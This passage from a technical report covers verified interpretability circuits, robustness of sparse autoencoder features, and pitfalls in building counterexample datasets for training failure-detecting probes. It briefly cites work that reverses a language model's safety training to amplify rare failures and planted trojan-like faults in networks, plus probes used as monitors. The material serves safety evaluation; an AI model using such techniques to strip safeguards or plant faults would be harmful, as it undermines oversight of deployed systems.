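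| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit shows why testing one component at a time isn't enough. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone changes the output, but removing both does not. The table uses the whole network as its quasi-minimal example because the one Hadad and colleagues give, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal.

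The last two circuits produce the same output in different ways: one reads x₂ directly, while the other calculates it from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. Proving that a circuit contains nothing superfluous therefore doesn't show that it is the only possible explanation.

In this example, the one-at-a-time method would remove v₆ and then stop, leaving five components even though v₁ works alone. The method is guaranteed to reach a subset-minimal circuit only if adding components can never break a working circuit, a property called monotonicity. The example lacks this property because adding v₂ to v₁ breaks the circuit.

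Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds under three conditions. The circuit must pass both robustness tests, the region for patched values must include the region for inputs, and any combination of component values from different inputs must be able to occur on a single input. The third condition is hard to meet. Even the taxi fragment fails it, because patching neuron A alone produced a combination of values that no real fuel level produces. Neurons in larger networks are likely to constrain each other in similar ways, so the proofs of minimality may not apply to those networks. The proofs of robustness don't depend on the third condition.

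A slower algorithm uses duality to look for the smallest circuit. It collects blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every working circuit includes at least one. It then finds the smallest circuit with a component from each set. This algorithm uses failed checks, but it stores sets of components instead of inputs. It also needs monotonicity. Without that property, it would return v₁ to v₅ in the XOR example. For a small digit classifier, testing groups of up to three neurons took thousands of verifier calls per image, and in some cases the resulting circuit was the same size as the one from the simpler method.

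### How robust are the certified circuits?

Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits they tested only on sample images. The table shows averages for the test with changing inputs. A component is a neuron in the digit classifier and an image filter in the other networks. A circuit is robust if it stays within the tolerance throughout the region, as every certified circuit does.

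| Task | Components in network | Sampling: size | Sampling: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, but the sampling-based ones took less than a second to find. The sampling method was also very basic. It tested each circuit only on unaltered copies of the three images whose outputs the circuit had to explain. The comparison therefore shows that a circuit can fail on inputs very close to the images used to find it, but not that only a verifier can prevent this. A gradient search that fed its counterexamples back into the circuit search might find nearly as robust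 circuits much faster, though without proving their robustness.

The results also depend on how agreement is measured. The main test limits the difference in the correct class's score. When the test instead required the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampling-based digit circuits were robust.

The regions are also small. In the digit test, no pixel value could change by more than 0.01. When the limit was raised to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, which is too large to simplify the network much.

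Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with fixed values were robust when the patched values changed. For digits, the certified circuits were slightly smaller than the others. For photographs, they kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average and took 90 minutes each to find.

The three classification tasks used only images that the networks classified correctly. As with the original indirect-object circuit, a close match on correct answers doesn't show that these circuits explain the networks' mistakes.

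### Do features survive a paraphrase?

Verifiers can also check explanations of language models, though only one layer at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders in five models. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses its features to approximate the computation in part of a layer instead of reconstructing the activations. They first compared the 20 most active features before and after a slight change to a sentence. As in the earlier comparison of circuits, they measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either.

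For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations of several paraphrases, defined a box that contained them all, and searched the box for the point whose features overlapped least with the original sentence's. Averaged over layers, the lowest overlap found ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across the autoencoders and transcoders when the paraphrases replaced one word with a synonym, and from 0.13 to 0.54 when another model rewrote the whole sentence. Many points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, so ordinary paraphrases may change the features less.

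A change in the features may correctly reflect a change in the model's computation rather than a fault in the explanation, since GPT-2 itself predicts a different next word for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. Conversely, an autoencoder that always activated the same features would have a perfect overlap but explain nothing.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how closely each autoencoder or transcoder matches the model. For an autoencoder, they looked for the smallest δ such that

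‖h − SAE(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ

for every activation vector h in the box. The left side is the largest error in any single activation. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and that of the part of the layer it imitates. A search finds an error that does occur in the box, while a verifier proves a limit that no error exceeds, so the true worst case lies between the two. For one-word changes in an early layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the median error found was 0.055 and the median proven limit was 0.225. For rewritten sentences, the figures were 0.187 and 1.935.

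In GPT-2, both figures rose in later layers because the explanations became less accurate there, not just because the verifier was imprecise.

### Training on the disagreements

Ladner and Althoff then retrained a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 in two ways. Adversarial training searches for counterexamples (points with large errors) and trains the autoencoder on them. Unlike the loop above, it doesn't require the new version to match the model on every earlier counterexample. Verification-aware training calculates a set that contains every possible error in the box and penalises the size of that set, without using individual counterexamples.

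With the paraphrase boxes, verification-aware training lowered the proven limit by about 90% compared with the standard autoencoder. The table gives the median proven limits from a separate test with fixed-size boxes.

| Largest change in any activation | Standard | Adversarial | Verification-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 174.0 | 94.6 |
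| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

Both kinds of training made the limit worse in the smallest boxes, probably because they reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs. Verification-aware training was clearly better than adversarial training only in the larger boxes. The comparison somewhat favours verification-aware training, which trains the autoencoder to be easy to verify as well as accurate. However, the errors found by a search were also smaller in the retrained autoencoders, so the improvement wasn't only in the proofs.

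Even the improved limit is loose. For the paraphrase boxes, its median was about 50, while the activations in a typical box differed from the centre by at most about 0.7. Verification-aware training also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which shortens the explanation but may leave out something important. Ladner and Althoff warn that even an accurate replacement can lack a feature for unsafe behaviour.

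The training did little to stabilise the features. To prove that a feature remains among the top 20, the verifier calculates the lowest and highest value that each feature can take in the box. The proof succeeds only if fewer than 20 other features can reach that feature's lowest value. After retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 met this condition. The true number of stable features may be higher, because the other features may not all be able to reach their highest values at the same time. Some of the instability may come from GPT-2 itself.

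A researcher could separate these causes by grouping the paraphrases by whether they change the model's prediction. Features that change while the prediction stays the same would be better candidates for correction, although the model can reach the same prediction in different ways.

Each of these proofs covers a single layer. A proof for the whole model would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the box for the next, and the boxes for layer 6 of GPT-2 were about five times too small for this. Checking one layer for one sentence took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop, so checking all 12 layers of GPT-2 on 200 sentences would take about 56 hours. To correct an explanation of a whole language model, researchers would have to replace the verifier with a search and report how many inputs they tried after the last correction.

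## How can a counterexample dataset mislead, and how should one be built?

A search finds only some failures, so a probe trained on its results can learn the wrong thing even if every label is correct. Most problems like this can be fixed, but several of the fixes need information that researchers have to record during the search.

### A probe that learns the battery level

Suppose a delivery robot sometimes drives over a crossing when it should stop. Two activations in one layer of its network matter here. The fault coordinate is +1 in failing states and −1 in passing ones. The battery coordinate is 4 when the battery is full and 0 when it is low, and is unrelated to the fault. In ordinary use, half of the failing states and half of the passing states have a full battery.

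A search that starts every run with a full battery and stops at the first failure will return only full-battery failures. Their mean activation is (1, 4). Passing states from ordinary use have a mean of (−1, 2), so the difference of means is

d = (1, 4) − (−1, 2) = (2, 2)

This direction is 45 degrees away from the fault coordinate and gives the battery as much weight as the fault. A probe that uses it simply adds the two coordinates:

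| State | Activations | Probe score | In the search dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing, full battery | (1, 4) | 5 | Yes |
| Failing, low battery | (1, 0) | 1 | No |
| Passing, full battery | (−1, 4) | 3 | Yes |
| Passing, low battery | (−1, 0) | −1 | Yes |

In the search dataset, every failing state scores 5 and no passing state scores above 3, so the AUROC is 1.0. In ordinary use, a low-battery failure scores lower than a passing state with a full battery. One of the four equally common pairings of a failing state with a passing state is therefore in the wrong order, and the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 4, which perfectly separates failing from passing states in the search dataset, would miss every low-battery failure. More states from the same search wouldn't change any of these numbers.

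The direction is also poorly suited to changing the robot's behaviour. Subtracting (2, 2) from a low-battery failure gives (−1, −2), but no real state has a battery coordinate of −2.

Using only passing states with full batteries as controls fixes this. Their mean is (−1, 4), so the difference becomes (2, 0) and the probe has an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary states too. A logistic probe without regularisation would have found this direction even with the original controls, because the full-battery passing states among them show that the battery alone doesn't separate the groups. But if every passing state had a low battery, either coordinate would separate the groups perfectly, and no method could determine from the data which one mattered. Joshi and colleagues likewise point out that an analysis of a language model can't recover sentiment and topic separately if they always change together.

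Researchers can spot this problem before they train a probe by measuring how well each recorded variable, such as battery level, speed, position or prompt length, predicts failure on its own. In the search dataset, battery level alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.75, which falls to 0.5 with full-battery controls. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) shows the need for this check, because two probes for finding failures in a language model's reasoning scored below a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

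Even after matching, a dataset without low-battery failures can't show whether the fault works the same way when the battery is low. A second search restricted to low-battery states could supply them. The best test set contains all four combinations of failure or safety with low or normal battery, in equal numbers. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) follows this design with photographs of celebrities. Hair colour and gender went together in 98% of the training images, but the 1,000 test images were divided equally among the four combinations.

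Real probes often depend on such correlations. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes on an image classifier to detect 148 kinds of object. For horses, they then trained a second probe to separate horseless images that the first probe had wrongly accepted from other horseless images. On average, the second kind of probe detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first, although its training data contained no examples of the object. The two probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.62. However, the first probe's errors determined which images were used, so some of them may have contained horse-like features as well as fields and fences.

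### Many copies of one failure

A search can return thousands of states that all show the same failure. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) measured this for an ordinary program by checking which code change fixed each crash. The fuzzer's rule counted 57,044 crashing inputs as unique, but they came from 9 bugs. One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for 2, and no run found all 9.

Grouping the crashes by the last three function calls reduced the count to 595, which was still 66 times too high. About 16% of these groups contained inputs from more than one bug, so keeping one input per group could have removed a rare bug altogether. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both overcounting bugs and grouping different bugs together in fuzzers for device firmware. Herter's *GPTrace* (2025) reports better results from using a language model to turn crash data into vectors and then clustering them.

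Policies have the same problem. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as distinct if they differed in either the starting state or the path, so their totals could include many near-copies. The number of groups also depends on which data are clustered. For the two-legged walker, crashes found by the fuzzer SeqDivFuzz formed 8 groups by starting conditions but only 2 by movement, while crashes found by random testing formed 2 groups by starting conditions and about 16 by movement. Movement is probably the better guide to what went wrong inside the network, but neither grouping identifies the cause. A researcher could test a group by checking whether the same patch repairs all its members.

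Near-copies also make a dataset seem larger than it is. If n states come from groups of m states each, and the activations within a group have a correlation of ρ, the states carry about as much information about an average as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 states from 10 runs of 20 states each and a correlation of 0.9, n_eff is only about 11.

The remedy is to cluster the failures, cap the number of states from each cluster, and report the numbers of both clusters and states. Researchers should also keep the original counts, because capping removes information about how often the search found each kind of failure.

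Adding synthetic variants of real examples also has limited value. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write new spam emails based on 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of examples this way raised the probes' AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, probably because they learned the language model's style.

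### States that don't occur in use

Replaying a counterexample shows that the violation is real, but the system may rarely or never meet that state. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. All the counterexamples produced real violations when the researchers ran them on the actual model. But one lay in a region where the earthquake data contained no cases of sliding, so the model had little to learn from there.

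For a policy, replaying the whole run from a permitted starting state answers both questions, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a stricter check, which runs each failing driving test several times on different simulators. In its example, a failure counts only if it happens every time on every simulator. This removes failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, but it also removes real failures that depend on chance. Storing each state's failure rate would let researchers decide later which states to keep.

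Changing an input can also change the correct answer. If a search alters an image of a 5 until it looks like a 6, a classifier that outputs "6" is correct. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) tested five programs that generate failures for image classifiers. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images as valid, but some of these no longer matched their original label. The checks agreed with human judges only 78% of the time, so a person should check a sample of the images.

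### One label for several causes

A specification can give the same label to failures with different causes, and averaging those failures can hide the less common causes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in simple maths problems and recorded which versions three language models got wrong. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's errors occurred when one fraction was 2/7. Each of the other two models also had a problem where a single value accounted for most of its errors (86% and 81%).

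Kim and colleagues went through all the versions, so this concentration doesn't come from a biased search. A sample of natural failures would have the same concentration. A probe trained on the juggling errors could learn to detect 2/7, and the other 18% of errors would have little influence on it. A researcher should study the errors with 2/7 separately from the rest. The best controls for the 2/7 errors are versions that contain 2/7 but that the model answers correctly, if there are any.

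Researchers can often divide the dataset by the path that led to each failure, as with the taxi's missed gas stations and overlong trips. If the paths don't suggest a division, they can cluster the failures instead. Either way, they need to check whether the groups differ in ways unrelated to the cause. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes*, for example, compares how often a probe misses different kinds of failure among reasoning traces of similar length.

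### Test data from the same search

A probe can score well by recognising runs from its training data, as the detector for MDPFuzz's crashes may have done. Researchers should therefore split the data by whole runs or families of runs. Checkervarty did the equivalent for conversations, keeping opening messages in the test data separate from those in the data used to decide when to stop training. Many of the test sets also paired a good and a bad reply to the same message, so a probe that responded only to the topic would have an AUROC of 0.5.

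Splitting by run isn't enough if every run produces the same kind of failure. To test whether a probe works on new kinds of failure, researchers can leave one kind out of the training data, test on it, and repeat for each kind. They can also test on failures from a different search method.

The choice of layer can also leak information from the test set. If a researcher tries 40 layers and reports the best test score, that score will be too high. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this by choosing each probe's layer using separate examples from the original model, then keeping that layer for every test on the modified model.

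### Precision when failures are rare

A balanced dataset gives no indication of how many of a probe's alarms will be correct in use. If a share π of states fail, and the probe flags a share D of failing states and a share F of passing ones, its precision is

precision = πD / ( πD + (1 − π)F )

Suppose a probe detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of passing states. If 1% of states fail, 10,000 states include 100 failures and 9,900 passing states. The probe flags 95 of the failures and 198 of the passing states, so only 32% of its alarms are correct.

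| Share of states that fail | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The AUROC is the same in every row, so it gives no warning of the problem.

In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured this effect with a detector for economic announcements in stock-market prices, comparing its output with official release dates. Precision was 100% on a set of candidate dates that all had an announcement, 91% on a set where 82% did, and 18% on a set where about 10% did. The formula had predicted 17.7% for the third set.

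The crash classifiers that Kang and colleagues tested show how this could affect a policy. In the worst case, a classifier trained on one fuzzer's crashes and tested on another's had a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, and its accuracy implies that it detected about 95% of crashes. Crashes made up about 30% of the data, so its precision was almost 90%. But the walker crashed in only 1.6% of random configurations, and at that rate the precision would be about 23%. Most of the other combinations had false-alarm rates below 1%, so their precision would be much higher.

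Low precision matters less if a second check follows. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that its probes detected few positive cases on all but one dataset when limited to a 1% false-alarm rate, but argues that a rate of 20% to 40% can be acceptable if the probe only selects cases for another monitor to examine. A balanced dataset can also still rank tools correctly. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for false citations, points out that their ranking by precision is the same at any failure rate because it depends only on the ratio D/F. The precision can still be very low. If 2% of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 alarms from one language model would be wrong.

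Researchers should measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary passing states rather than on matched controls, which resemble failures and may set off the probe more often. Estimating a 2% false-alarm rate to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 8,400 passing states, which are easy to collect when nearly all states pass. If researchers use the probe to find more failures, they have to verify each state it flags. In the example with 32% precision, about two-thirds of the flagged states would be passing states.

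### Reweighting the failures

Researchers can sometimes correct for a search that finds certain failures too often. Let p(x) be the probability of state x in ordinary use and q(x) the probability that the search returns it. Each state then gets the importance weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Suppose a search for the robot's failures returns 90 with a full battery and 10 with a low one, while ordinary failures divide equally between the two. Each full-battery failure then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each low-battery failure gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. A probe that detects every full-battery failure and no low-battery ones catches 90% of the failures in the dataset. Weighting lowers this estimate to 50%, the correct figure for ordinary use. But the weighted estimate depends heavily on the 10 low-battery failures. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², shows that the 100 weighted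 states provide only about as much information as 36 unweighted ones.

If the search never returns low-battery failures, q(x) is 0 for those states and no weighting can make up for their absence. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by also sampling some states from the ordinary distribution. If a share λ of the states comes from that distribution, no weight can exceed 1/λ.

Reweighting works best when both probabilities are known. A language model assigns a probability to every response, so researchers can sample from an altered version that fails more often and calculate the weights exactly. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, alter a model by reversing the effect of its safety training. Reweighting gave accurate failure rates for short pieces of code, where the failure always takes the same form. It was sometimes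 far off for longer functions, where failures take several forms and the altered model doesn't always produce all of them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces a form of failure that is common in the original model, a few responses get enormous weights and the estimate can become very unreliable.

For most fuzzers and verifiers, nobody can calculate q(x). A fuzzer's chance of returning a state depends on everything it has tried before, and a solver returns the first solution it reaches. For photographs or traffic scenes, p(x) is unknown too. In these cases, a separate test on natural data has to replace reweighting.

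### A procedure for building the dataset

These remedies suggest the following order of work:

1. Write down the specification, which starting states or inputs can occur, and how long a run may last.
2. Draw a random sample from ordinary use. Record the failure rate and any variables that might differ between failing and passing states, then set part of the sample aside for the final test.
3. Run at least two kinds of search, each several times. For every failure, store the method, the run, the state it developed from and, if available, its probability.
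4. Replay each failure on the system that will record the activations, and store how often it fails.
5. Group the failures by likely cause and cap the size of each group.
6. Find passing states that match each failure on the recorded variables, and add ordinary passing states as a second set of controls.
7. Try to predict failure from the recorded variables alone. If this works, improve the matching, unless the variable is part of the cause.
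8. Split the data by run and by cause. Choose the layer, the type of probe and the threshold before looking at any test results.
9. Test on a kind of failure left out of training, on failures from another search method, and on the sample from step 2. Report the results separately, with the precision at the natural failure rate.
10. Patch the direction or components that the analysis found, and compare the effect with that of random ones.

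The exception in step 7 matters because matching can remove what a researcher wants to study, such as the fuel level in the taxi example.

Grouping and capping may leave only a few failures, but that can be enough for a first probe. With 1 to 10 positive examples, Tyagi and Heimersheim got better results from adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples than from using equal numbers of both. The average AUROC gain was 0.045 for detecting spam and 0.055 for detecting dishonest answers, but it almost disappeared with 50 or more positive examples. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) tested extra negatives on tissue images in which the source hospital was correlated with the diagnosis. A moderate number made the classifier depend less on the hospital, but a very large number made its results worse. Ordinary passing states are therefore useful alongside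 matched controls, but they don't replace them.

### The missing comparison

It's still unclear whether verified counterexamples make better data than ordinary samples, because each existing experiment tests only part of the question. Two searches of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that compared the two directly, but searches this narrow could have missed one. The closest work is by Kang and colleagues, who trained crash classifiers but didn't use activations.

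A direct comparison needs a network with a known fault. One option is a taxi policy with hand-written weights and an extra neuron that suppresses the signal to refuel when the passenger's destination is in one corner of the grid. A model checker could list every state in which this breaks the fuel rule. Researchers would then build four datasets of 400 labelled states each. If 1% of states fail in ordinary use, the datasets would look like this:

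| Source | Failing states | Passing states |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling | About 4 | About 396, including the closest matches to the failures |
| Natural failures | 200, from about 20,000 random states | 200 matched controls |
| Fuzzing | 200 | 200 matched controls |
| Verification | 200 | 200 matched controls |

The natural-failures dataset is essential because without it, a good result for fuzzing could just mean that 200 failures are more useful than 4. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with equal computing time instead of equal numbers of states, since collecting 200 natural failures may take far longer than finding 200 with a fuzzer.

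Each dataset would go through the same analysis and get three scores:

- Recovery of the fault is the cosine between the direction found and the true one, or the rank of the planted neuron among all neurons. In the robot example, the confounded direction has a cosine of 0.71 and the corrected one has a cosine of 1.
- Transfer is the AUROC on natural failures that none of the datasets contain, along with the detection rate at 1% false alarms.
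- Causal effect is the drop in the probability of failure when researchers remove the direction or neuron from the network and run the model checker again. They would also have to check that the taxi still completes its jobs.

The searches need equal conditions too. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) compares guided and random fuzzing with the same starting inputs, mutations, validity checks and number of queries. In one of its nine tests, guided fuzzing had a failure discovery rate of 12.7%, compared with 1.1% for random fuzzing. A higher discovery rate doesn't show that the failures are better data. Each search should also run many times, and the analysis should treat each run as one observation.

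The researchers would also need a copy of the network without the planted fault. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that untampered networks can have natural weaknesses that behave like planted ones. If a search finds the same failure in both copies, the planted neuron isn't its cause. Testing several faults of different kinds and strengths would make the result more general. Some of them should come from training, because a hand-written fault in a single neuron is unusually easy to locate.

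If natural failures scored much better than natural sampling, and fuzzing did as well as natural failures, a fuzzer would provide useful data with little effort. If fuzzing did worse on transfer but as well on causal effect, its failures would still help find the fault, but a detector would need natural failures too. Verification would be worth the extra effort only if its dataset scored higher than the fuzzer's, or if it found a fault that the fuzzer missed.
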